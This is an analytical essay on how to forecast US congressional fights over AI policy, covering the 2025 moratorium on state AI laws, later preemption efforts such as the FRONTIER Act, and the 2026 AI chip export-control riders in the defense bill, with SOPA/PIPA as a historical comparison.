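House procedure also favored the ban. The special rule for the bill allowed no amendment to remove the ban, so it would pass if the bill did. The Republicans threatening to defeat the bill mostly wanted changes to Medicaid, clean energy tax credits and the deduction for state and local taxes. Leaders met enough of those demands to pass the bill, including the ban, 215–214 on May 22.

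On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known about the ban when she voted for the bill and would have voted no if she had. MeriTalk quotes her calling the ban "a pause for 10 years in federalism." If she had voted no, the bill would have failed 214–215. Leaders would almost certainly have tried again, because two other Republicans had missed the vote and the ban was easy to drop, so her objection would have endangered the ban much more than the bill.

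The ban took up about two pages of a bill of more than 1,000, so House Republicans were silent about it in May at least partly because members hadn't noticed it. A forecaster should treat silence about an obscure provision as missing information rather than support, and expect criticism to grow once outside groups publicize it.

Greene also said she would vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the ban still in it. With everyone present and all Democrats opposed, House Republicans could lose three votes and still pass the bill, so she could not defeat it alone. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that other House members were making the same threat.

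### The rewrite for the Senate

Many people who bet against the ban expected it to fail under the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget provisions out of reconciliation bills. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, one trader argued in the comments on *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* that enacting the ban would in effect require the Senate to end the filibuster.

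Senate Republicans had the same worry. *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of Transformer, a weekly AI policy newsletter, describes how the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban to tie it to broadband funding. Under the text that committee chair Ted Cruz published on June 5, states could still regulate AI, but those that did could lose their share of $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which helps states extend high-speed internet.

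The parliamentarian first let the text through, then asked Cruz to change it after Democrats argued that its wording also put at risk the roughly $42 billion that Congress had given the program in 2021. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, she ruled that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule after the committee specified that the condition would not cover all of the 2021 money.

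The redraft made the ban much weaker on paper. An even split of $500 million among fifty states would give each $10 million, which a large state could give up to keep its laws. Opponents still feared that the condition would apply to more of the program's money than Cruz said.

The traders who relied on the Byrd rule correctly predicted that the ban would fail, but the rule didn't stop it. The parliamentarian approved the text in late June, which removed the obstacle they were counting on and raised the ban's chances. The remaining obstacle was the vote-a-rama, where a simple majority could strike the ban.

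### How many Republican senators it took

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats. If every Democrat and three Republicans voted to strike the ban, the vote would be 50–50 and the amendment would fail, so opponents of the ban needed four Republicans.

Andrews counts four Republican senators who vocally opposed the ban from the start of the Senate debate. One was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state bans using AI to copy a musician's voice without permission. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to the ban as federal overreach. Josh Hawley of Missouri said he was willing to work with Democrats to remove it, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said states should be free to experiment.

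Going by public statements, opponents thus had exactly the 51 votes they needed, and Senate procedure guaranteed them a chance to use those votes. But Cruz could save the ban by winning over one of the four.

Paul and Johnson objected to the federal government overriding the states at all, so Cruz could not satisfy them without giving up the ban. Blackburn objected that the ban would undo particular laws, on recording artists and on child sexual abuse material, and Cruz could exempt those laws. A forecaster who had asked each of the four opponents what would change their mind would have picked Blackburn as the most likely to make a deal.

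Seventeen Republican governors, a majority of the party's governors, opposed the ban in a letter organized by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. More than 260 state legislators also wrote in opposition. A Republican senator who opposed the ban could cite the governors to show that she was not siding with Democrats.

### A deal that lasted a day

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a new version that cut the ban from ten years to five and kept the broadband condition. It let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws, including laws on online child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

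Reason describes a disagreement among specialists over that last phrase. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, warned that the phrase would lead to lawsuits and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, thought the exemption made those laws more likely to survive. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the new version a giveaway to technology companies.

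Even with Blackburn's support, Cruz could count on at most 50 Republican votes if Hawley, Johnson and Paul all stayed opposed. That was enough, because Vice President Vance could break a tie. If Susan Collins of Maine had also voted no, Cruz would have been one vote short. She had been less prominent in the debate than the other four, but she became a sponsor of the amendment to strike the ban.

Cruz said afterward that the compromise could have "passed easily," which would mean he had won over more senators than public statements suggested. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, also quote Jim Steyer, the head of a children's advocacy group that fought the ban, as saying that hours before the vote it had looked as if the ban might survive. Since both sides described the vote as close, it probably was, and a fair estimate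 of the ban's chances on Sunday night would have been near even.

Late on Monday Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying that the people who most needed protection did not accept its wording. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law. Cruz said that President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement," and he blamed "outside interests" for its collapse. Blackburn had strong reasons to listen to critics at home, since five weeks later she announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee.

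One senator abandoned the compromise within two days, despite the president's support and the Commerce chair's work. She had spent the weeks before it telling voters that the ban would hurt children and musicians. Once the groups she had cited rejected the compromise, she would have had to defend it to them if she had kept supporting it.

### Why the vote was 99–1

Blackburn and Cantwell offered the amendment to strike the ban, and the Senate adopted it 99–1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz had already withdrawn the compromise. Axios reports that he suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how individual senators voted, and that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. If she had agreed to a voice vote, the Senate would still have removed the ban that night, but without a 99–1 count.

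By the time senators voted on whether to strike the ban on state AI laws, its opponents already had a majority. A Republican who still supported the ban could not save it by voting no, and would only have put himself on record against 40 attorneys general and most Republican governors. Even Cruz voted to strike it, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

The vote therefore shows that the ban had lost its majority, but it is weak evidence of how many senators wanted to block state AI laws. The best evidence of that is from the weekend before the vote, when about 50 of the 53 Republican senators had said nothing against a five-year version of the ban and its author thought it would pass.

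Guthrie's reaction was a better guide to what would happen next than the 99–1 vote. He told reporters that the committee would keep working on it and that he hoped to have "state preemption in the end." He could act on that because he chaired the House committee responsible for AI. House Republican leaders began another attempt within five months, though a forecaster who took the vote at face value would have expected none for years.

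### How forecasting questions defined the ban

The rewrites made forecasting harder because several websites had written questions about a ban that kept changing. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, opened on June 6, the day after Cruz released his text. A ban of any length would count, including one tied to federal money. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), on another site, opened on June 30, the day after the compromise, and required a ban of at least five years.

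The creator of the Manifold market *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* had to clarify its terms repeatedly as the Senate changed the bill's text. Under the final terms, a funding penalty would count as a moratorium only if it was so severe that no state would realistically regulate AI. A penalty of $500 million or less per state would not count, while one of $40 billion might. Cruz's version put a total of $500 million at stake across all states.

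Suppose Blackburn had kept to the deal and the compromise had become law. The questions would have given different answers.

| Question | What counted | Answer if the compromise had become law |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | A ban of any length, including a funding condition | Yes |
| Metaculus | A ban of at least five years in the signed bill | Probably yes |
| Manifold, ten-year ban | A ten-year ban, or a penalty that amounts to one | No |
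| Manifold, by July 14 | The provision in the House committee's bill | Unclear |

A trader on the last of these questions asked whether the current version would count, and the answer affected the price more than anything a senator said that week.

All the questions resolved no or were heading there, so the final probabilities look accurate, but they aren't evidence of foresight. Metaculus forecasters reached 0.1% after the Senate had voted, and Good Judgment Open's crowd finished at 3% on a question that stayed open until January 2026, six months after the ban had come out of the bill. A forecaster who gave 3% on the evening of June 29 would have been right about the outcome but badly overconfident.

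### The Medicaid cuts in the same bill

The same bill cut federal Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over ten years. Several Republican senators criticized those cuts at least as strongly as anyone had criticized the AI ban, and then voted for them.

Hawley is the clearest case, because he attacked both the AI ban and the Medicaid cuts. In May 2025 he wrote in *The New York Times* that cutting health insurance for the working poor was "morally wrong and politically suicidal." On July 1 he voted to strike the AI ban. Hours later, after leaders had added money for rural hospitals and delayed some of the Medicaid cuts, he voted for the bill that contained them. Two weeks later he introduced a bill to reverse some of those cuts.

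Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also voted yes, after winning special terms for her state, and told reporters right after the vote that she did not like the bill. In the House, a dozen Republicans had said in an April letter that they would not support a bill that reduced Medicaid coverage for vulnerable people. Only two House Republicans voted against the final version.

A forecaster could not have predicted from the tone of these statements that the AI ban would fall and the Medicaid cuts would stay. Leaders had more to lose by giving in on Medicaid. The Medicaid savings helped pay for the tax cuts, and conservatives such as Johnson were demanding more savings, so every concession to Hawley risked losing a conservative vote. The AI ban funded nothing, and hardly any Republican's vote for the bill depended on keeping it, so dropping it made the bill easier to pass.

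Senators could get separate votes on Medicaid too. Collins offered an amendment to double the fund for rural hospitals by raising the tax rate on top incomes, and it failed 22–78. Many senators disliked the tax increase, while striking the AI ban required no tradeoff.

Three Republican senators, Collins, Paul and Tillis, voted against the whole bill. Collins and Tillis cited the Medicaid cuts, while Paul objected to the $5 trillion increase in the debt limit. Tillis had announced two days earlier that he would not run again. One more Republican vote against the bill would have defeated it, so Blackburn, Hawley and Johnson could each have blocked it. Because an amendment had removed the ban on state AI laws, none of them had to decide whether to defeat the bill over it.

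### The defense bill in November and December 2025

In the fall of 2025, the White House and House leaders tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense authorization bill. President Trump wrote in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state systems (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was working to add the ban to the bill's final text.

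Judging by statements from powerful people, this attempt had better prospects than the first. In May a committee chair had added the ban to a bill with little notice, but now the president and the second-ranking Republican in the House were publicly asking for it.

Senate procedure made a ban harder to pass in the defense bill, which needed 60 votes, than in the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority. To reach 60, Republicans would have to keep the support of at least seven Democrats. A rider on AI also normally needs the consent of the senior members of the two commerce committees, including Cantwell, who had cosponsored the amendment to strike the first ban. Senator Brian Schatz, another Democrat on her committee, was promising to block the new one.

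Leaders could in theory have put the ban in the final text anyway, forcing its opponents to accept it or vote against the defense bill, but that would have been too risky with their own party split. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* describes opposition from prominent Trump supporters, Republican state officials and members of Congress, and notes that the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Supporters therefore had nothing to offer Democrats in return.

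On November 26, about 80 House Democrats signed a letter opposing both the ban in the defense bill and a leaked draft executive order (Office of Rep. Matsui 2025). They cited the 99–1 vote as proof that the Senate had already rejected the idea. Like most such letters, it did not commit its signers to any vote, but it suggested that Republican leaders would struggle to find the Democratic support they needed.

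Six days later Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban but that leaders were still looking for other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure controversial and said that "both sides are kind of dug in," according to a report in *The Hill* cited in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. A proposal is close to dead when the leader who schedules Senate votes describes it that way in the week it needs to be settled. Congress enacted the defense bill later that month without the ban.

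At least one group, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), forecast the outcome correctly, and for the right reason, before it was clear. It judged that the defense-bill effort seemed "unlikely to succeed" and that the whole push would most likely produce nothing, because a ban would need enough Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster and a deal acceptable to both industry and its critics might not exist.

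### The executive order of December 11, 2025

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws nine days after Scalise's remark. The law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, explains that federal agencies must consider limiting some grants to states that either do not enact AI laws or agree not to enforce them. The Commerce Department must also restrict certain broadband money for states whose AI laws it judges burdensome. This is close to what Cruz proposed in June, except that it uses money Congress had already provided.

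The president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the Justice Department's new AI Litigation Task Force has to sue and persuade judges that particular state laws are invalid. The laws remain in force until a court agrees.

Congressional opposition was about as loud as before but mattered much less. According to *Trump tries to block state AI laws himself*, Schatz said he would work on a bill to repeal the order within days. That threat deserved almost no weight in a forecast, because a Republican majority leader would have had to bring the bill to a vote, and it would then have had to win 60 senators and survive a veto. His earlier threat to block the rider in the defense bill had been worth taking seriously because the sponsors needed Democratic votes.

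Forecasters had to read their question closely to know whether the order counted. In November the creator of Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* had clarified that an executive order would not count, since it is not a law. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, had instead predicted that Trump would issue an unconstitutional order to ban state AI legislation. In April 2026 traders on Manifold's *SOAI#10* gave an 82% chance that the report's writers would grade their own prediction as correct.

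That prediction was reasonable, because a president can issue an order without a vote and the White House had floated a draft before Congress refused to act. It may not have come fully true, because the order targets state laws through lawsuits and grants rather than banning them directly, and courts decide what is unconstitutional.

### Bills that offered federal rules in exchange

The order also directed White House officials to recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. They released their framework on March 20, 2026. It was a template for Congress and had no legal force.

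Blackburn, who had brought down the 2025 ban, was by then drafting a preemption bill herself. Biometric Update reports that she presented her draft, the Trump America AI Act, as a way to write the president's order into law and called for "one federal rulebook for AI." When she left the 2025 deal, she had objected to blocking state laws before Congress passed protections of its own, so her opposition was conditional. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* notes that her version contains strict safeguards for children. A forecaster who had listed her only as an opponent of preemption would have misjudged her in 2026.

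On the day the White House released its framework, House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect the states' power to regulate AI. They knew the bill could not get a vote in a Republican-controlled House, but introducing it showed voters and Republican negotiators where they stood.

Four days after the framework came out, Manifold traders gave a 24% chance that a federal law preempting state AI regulation would pass by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends. The question's creator had defined preemption broadly, so even a narrow clause or a funding penalty would count. Only 13 people had traded, so the price was a rough estimate. It was far above the 3% starting estimate for a single bill, but the higher number was defensible because the president wanted a law and several members were writing one. By December 4, 2026, no such law had passed. That doesn't show 24% was wrong,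 since events with that probability fail to happen about three times in four, but the lack of Democratic votes in the Senate was already a reason for a lower number in March.

Jung, who works at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, likewise concluded from the defeats of 2025 that preempting state laws would require a bipartisan compromise. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of one, a 269-page bill they called the Great American AI Act.

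The draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. The draft would also have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. This was the first serious version in which supporters of state laws would have gained federal rules in return for losing some state ones.

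Trahan had signed the House Democrats' letter against the defense-bill ban about six months earlier. Its signers opposed freezing state laws "when there are no meaningful federal protections in place," and offered to work on robust federal legislation. Her draft was consistent with the letter, and a forecaster who had read the letter closely could have seen that she had room to make a deal.

The scope of the preemption was unclear. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the bill itself did not distinguish this from preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, by contrast, reported that the same draft would not override the Illinois law.

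Safety groups attacked the draft immediately. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argued that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but that it would do more harm than good unless the sponsors changed its sweeping preemption. Such criticism is more informative than a flat rejection because it shows the sponsors what change would win the critic over.

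### The retreat from a uniform standard

On July 23, seven weeks after the draft, the sponsors introduced its frontier AI portions as the FRONTIER Act, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a national framework for the most advanced models. In the announcement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects statements from members of Congress, the sponsors said the bill would create "a uniform national standard" on transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

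The preemption was narrower than before. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter that praised the bill, explains that it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), state attorneys general who opted in could have enforced the federal penalties. The changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement but still objected to the preemption.

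By October many Democrats expected to win both chambers in the midterm elections. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some of them feared Republicans would push through their own AI bill between the election and January. The possible bills included the FRONTIER Act and one that Thune was reportedly negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, although those talks were far from a deal. The fear was reasonable, since leaders often attach riders to the year's last big bills. But Senate Republicans still needed seven Democratic votes, and Democrats who expected to control the agenda in January had little reason to provide them without major concessions.

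Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan then released a revised FRONTIER Act that sets minimum federal rules and no longer overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the two other major frontier AI bills in Congress also leave stronger state laws in place, and calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. A year earlier, the president and House leaders had been trying to override nearly all state AI laws.

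Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan says she is still talking to him. Many Republicans and AI companies were willing to accept federal rules mainly to get a single national standard. Without it, Trahan can expect more support from Democrats and safety groups but less from the Republicans whose votes she would need in the Senate.

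The change also affects how forecasters should read their questions. Under Manifold's terms, a federal law does not count as preemption if it only displaces state rules that conflict with it and has no express clause aimed at state AI laws. A question asking whether Congress had preempted state AI laws could therefore resolve no even if Congress passed the revised FRONTIER Act.

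## AI chip export controls in the annual defense bill

Members of both parties praise limits on selling AI chips to China, and few speak against them, whereas the ban on state AI laws had loud opponents in both parties. The chip limits can still fail, because the president and the people who negotiate the final defense bill matter more than the members making speeches.

Companies such as Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, need the Commerce Department's permission to sell advanced chips to China. An administration can loosen those rules without Congress, so some senators want to put limits into law. Negotiators dropped the senators' first attempt from the defense bill in December 2025. A year later, the text House Republicans published included new chip limits.

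### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China or other adversaries. The Senate included the act in its fiscal 2026 defense bill, which it passed 77–20 in October 2025. Banks's office later said the act had "passed the Senate", in a statement carried by WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That is true, but senators were voting on the whole defense bill, so the 77 votes are weak evidence of support for the act itself.

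The House had passed its own defense bill without the act, so the negotiators had to decide whether to include it in the final bill. Nvidia lobbied to keep it out, with support from the White House, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026). Banks has since said that the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The negotiators left the act out, as they did the ban on state AI laws. The same week, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which was one generation behind its best. The act would have put a condition on those sales.

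The idea partly survived. According to Banks, the administration built the act's core principles into its January 2026 rule on H200 sales. A question on whether Congress would enact the GAIN AI Act resolved no, but one on whether American buyers would get some form of priority could have resolved yes a month later.

### Three chip bills in 2026

In July 2026, Banks announced that his new bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was in the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027. Two days later, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move to add three export-control measures to the defense bill. *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that by September, Senate Republicans had agreed to include the three measures in a managers' amendment. All three had bipartisan support.

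| Bill | Lead senator | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks, Indiana Republican | No sales to China and other countries of concern of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton, Arkansas Republican | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Republican | U.S. controls on foreign companies' chipmaking equipment if their governments don't adopt matching ones |

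The AI OVERWATCH Act would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it is meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely in data centers abroad.

The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own bill in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the House later passed it without equivalent provisions. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version because the Senate's bill had stalled until after the elections.

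A forecaster who looked only at how far each proposal had advanced would have given the 2026 chip bills a lower chance than the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. The Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its defense bill, but in September 2026 the managers' amendment was still only an agreement about what the Senate would consider.

### The last consent

For a rider on chip exports, the "four corners" are the chairs and senior minority members of the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. By September there was good evidence of where most of them stood. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, was campaigning for the bills. House Foreign Affairs had approved a version of the chip-tracking bill 42–0 in March. That unanimous vote makes a veto from the committee unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the chair will fight for a rider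 in December.

That left Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chair of Senate Banking, who had not publicly backed the bills. His position mattered more than most of what other senators were saying. On September 23, for example, Warren, Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington to press Republicans for votes on chip controls. Republicans had already agreed to put the bills in the managers' amendment, and Democrats couldn't schedule the defense bill themselves, so the event was a good way to publicize the Democrats' position but gave forecasters little reason to change their probabilities.

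Industry groups wrote to congressional leaders in early September, asking them to keep Cotton's bill out of the defense bill. They argued that Cotton's bill would make foreign customers distrust American technology. The lead group's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. Most of the big AI companies were lobbying against the legislation, but Anthropic was not. The Dutch government objected to Ricketts's bill on behalf of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing equipment.

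A year earlier, similar lobbying had helped remove the GAIN AI Act. But in November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and the company reinstated him 11 days later. Reports that China had obtained Nvidia chips in violation of export controls angered members of both parties, according to Digital Journal's *US Congress eyes tightened chip controls after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

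On December 3, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang, Scott approved adding the three bills to the defense package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying this was the first time he had signaled support. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that his was the last approval needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The timing suggests that the scandal made it harder for Scott to refuse, although he might have agreed without it.

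At the hearing, Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks asked whether that meant he now favored the bill Nvidia had lobbied against. A year earlier, Huang had called the bill harmful to the United States, but he told Banks he did not remember saying so.

Lobbyists still won some concessions. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that under the softened MATCH Act, companies such as ASML would need U.S. permission to service restricted equipment in China. An earlier draft had banned such servicing outright. The bill also gives allied governments 150 days to adopt their own controls. An industry that can't get a rider removed will often settle for changes like these. A forecaster should expect the rider that becomes law to be weaker than the one in the summer draft, and check whether the weaker version still meets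 the question's criteria.

### What the president's silence meant

By early December, Trump had not said whether he wanted the three bills in the defense package. In September, his spokesman had answered the Democrats by defending the administration's record on export controls. But Trump had repeatedly favored keeping Blackwell chips away from China. Banks presented the AI OVERWATCH Act as a way to write the president's policy into law, which made the bill awkward for the White House to oppose.

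A president's silence is informative only if he would probably have spoken by then had he objected. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% chance that Trump seriously opposes the riders. In July, Trump would probably have ignored a committee draft either way, so his silence is almost no evidence. Suppose that by December he would have a 30% chance of still being silent if he opposed the riders and an 80% chance if he didn't. His silence then lowers the probability that he opposes them to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.48), or 20%.

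The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that an opposed president would stay publicly silent 30% of the time. Al-Eqtisadiah notes that the White House and other parts of the administration usually press for last changes while negotiators reconcile the two chambers' bills, and they can do so privately. If the figure were 60%, the same calculation would give 33%. Reports of private pressure are therefore better evidence than the absence of a public statement. In 2025 the White House supported Nvidia's campaign, whereas in 2026 negotiators had reportedly made only slight changes to the bills by the time Scott agreed.

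Trump's silence is also weaker evidence about some of the bills than about others. He had a known view on selling Blackwell chips, but the MATCH Act would commit him to a dispute with the Netherlands and Japan if they didn't adopt controls of their own. He might also have objected to the 30-day congressional review, since presidents often dislike losing discretion even over a policy they support.

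Trump could still object after the text came out, as he did to the stopgap spending bill in December 2024, but a defense bill is harder to block. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in it because he wanted more defense spending and money for the Iran war. That is slightly overstated, since Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020. Congress overrode him, 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate, which is better evidence that a defense bill can pass over his objections than that he would have to sign it.

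Marketplace also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, as putting the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. This estimate doesn't directly give the chance that all three would pass, which depends on how closely the bills' outcomes were linked. They were closely linked, because the bills needed the same consents and were in the same package. Once Scott had agreed to all three, the chance that all of them would pass was probably much closer to the chance that any of them would than if the bills had been independent. With an independent 65% chance for each bill, at least two would pass 72% of the time, and all three only 27% of the time.

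### The text of December 8

The latest text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated December 8, 2026, at 5:30 p.m. It includes a water projects bill and a forestry bill, so leaders were willing to attach large riders that have little to do with defense.

*В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes two limits on chip exports. The Commerce Department would have to deny every license to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran. Shipments of certain chips to mainland China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The second limit closely follows the administration's January 2026 rule on the H200, so the bill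 would write part of the president's current policy into law, and a later administration couldn't easily undo it.

For these two limits, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the defense bill itself, which Congress passes every year, so a forecaster could reasonably go above 90%. RIA Novosti's short report does not mention chip tracking or chipmaking equipment, the subjects of the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Reports that all the necessary leaders had agreed to those two acts are strong evidence that they would be included, but a forecaster should check that they are in the bill before going that high. Even Scott said only that the three bills *could* accompany the next legislation that Congress passes and the president signs, in remarks on December 7 reported in EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

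A question that asks whether H.R. 8800 will become law could resolve no even if Congress enacts the defense bill with every chip provision in it. The House passed its defense bill under that number, which appears on the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page, but the December text is a new bill whose number is left blank.

The Senate's side wanted both the GAIN AI Act and the 2026 chip bills, and in each case the House had passed a defense bill without them. In both years, a provision's presence in one chamber's text or absence from the other's was weak evidence of the final outcome. The 2026 bills had the consent of every leader who could have blocked them, and the White House was not known to be campaigning against them. A forecaster can compare the two chambers' texts to see which riders are in dispute, but predicting how the dispute will end requires finding out what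 the committee leaders and the White House want.

### An antitrust exemption

A second AI rider received much less attention. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so AI companies that cooperate on safety, for example by agreeing to delay a dangerous model, could face lawsuits. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation earlier that year. Gold notes that the effort had become more significant as the debate over AI safety intensified.

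Before September, most forecasters who were following legislators' statements would have missed the rider. That obscurity may have helped it, as it helps other provisions attached to larger bills. Now that the rider is public, critics of the AI companies may object to exempting them from any law, and people who think safety rules are a cover for limiting competition may see an exemption as proof of that.

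The chip bills' supporters had spent months getting consent from the banking and foreign affairs leaders, but that consent does not help an antitrust rider, which falls under the Judiciary Committees. The relevant leaders were Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin in the Senate and Jim Jordan and Jamie Raskin in the House. A forecaster who knew in September only that senators had secured the exemption should have put its chance of becoming law well below 50%. Support from all four leaders, or the same language in the House bill, would have justified a much higher estimate.

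## Earlier technology bills that met loud opposition

Most 2026 AI bills are unresolved, but Congress has settled several earlier technology bills that drew as much protest, and the outcomes were very different. In January 2012, a one-day protest by websites and their users stopped two copyright bills. In March 2024, TikTok users flooded congressional offices with calls against a bill, and the House passed it 352–65 six days later.

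### Opponents who won before the vote

In 2011 senators introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) and House members introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), both aimed at foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. Both would have let the Justice Department obtain court orders requiring American companies to stop directing users or payments to such sites. Film studios and record companies supported the bills. Internet companies and civil liberties groups warned that they would lead to censorship of legal sites.

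For months PIPA looked likely to pass the Senate. The Judiciary Committee had approved it without a dissenting vote, and about 40 senators had sponsored it. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had placed a hold on the bill, but Majority Leader Harry Reid planned to overcome the hold with a cloture vote on January 24, 2012.

On January 18 Wikipedia shut down its English site for a day. More than 7 million people signed a Google petition, according to KQED's *SOPA, PIPA, Anti-Piracy Bills That Were Focus of Internet Protest*. That day senators who had cosponsored the bill began to abandon it. Dark Reading's *SOPA Backers Lose Ground* quotes one of them, Orrin Hatch of Utah, calling the bill "simply not ready for prime time." Hatch had shown some doubt before the protest. A week earlier, he and five other Republicans had asked Reid to delay the vote.

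The ACLU opposed the bills, and its *The Internet Goes Dark*, written the day after the protest, counts 26 senators who had withdrawn their support. That count probably includes many who had never formally cosponsored PIPA. The New American quotes a tally by the website OpenCongress that still listed 35 supporters, 34 of them cosponsors, along with 18 opponents and 12 senators leaning against.

Cloture on PIPA needed 60 votes, so its 35 supporters needed 25 more. Another 30 senators were publicly against the bill or leaning that way, 11 short of the 41 needed to block it. By then Reid had the harder job. If all 30 voted no, he needed 25 of the 35 senators who had not taken a position, while opponents needed only 11 of them.

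The Washington Times (2012) reports that Reid had insisted earlier that week that the vote would go ahead. He postponed it on Friday, January 20. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee and sponsored SOPA, had said on Tuesday that he expected his committee to take up the bill again in February, but on Friday he also postponed the committee's work on the bill.

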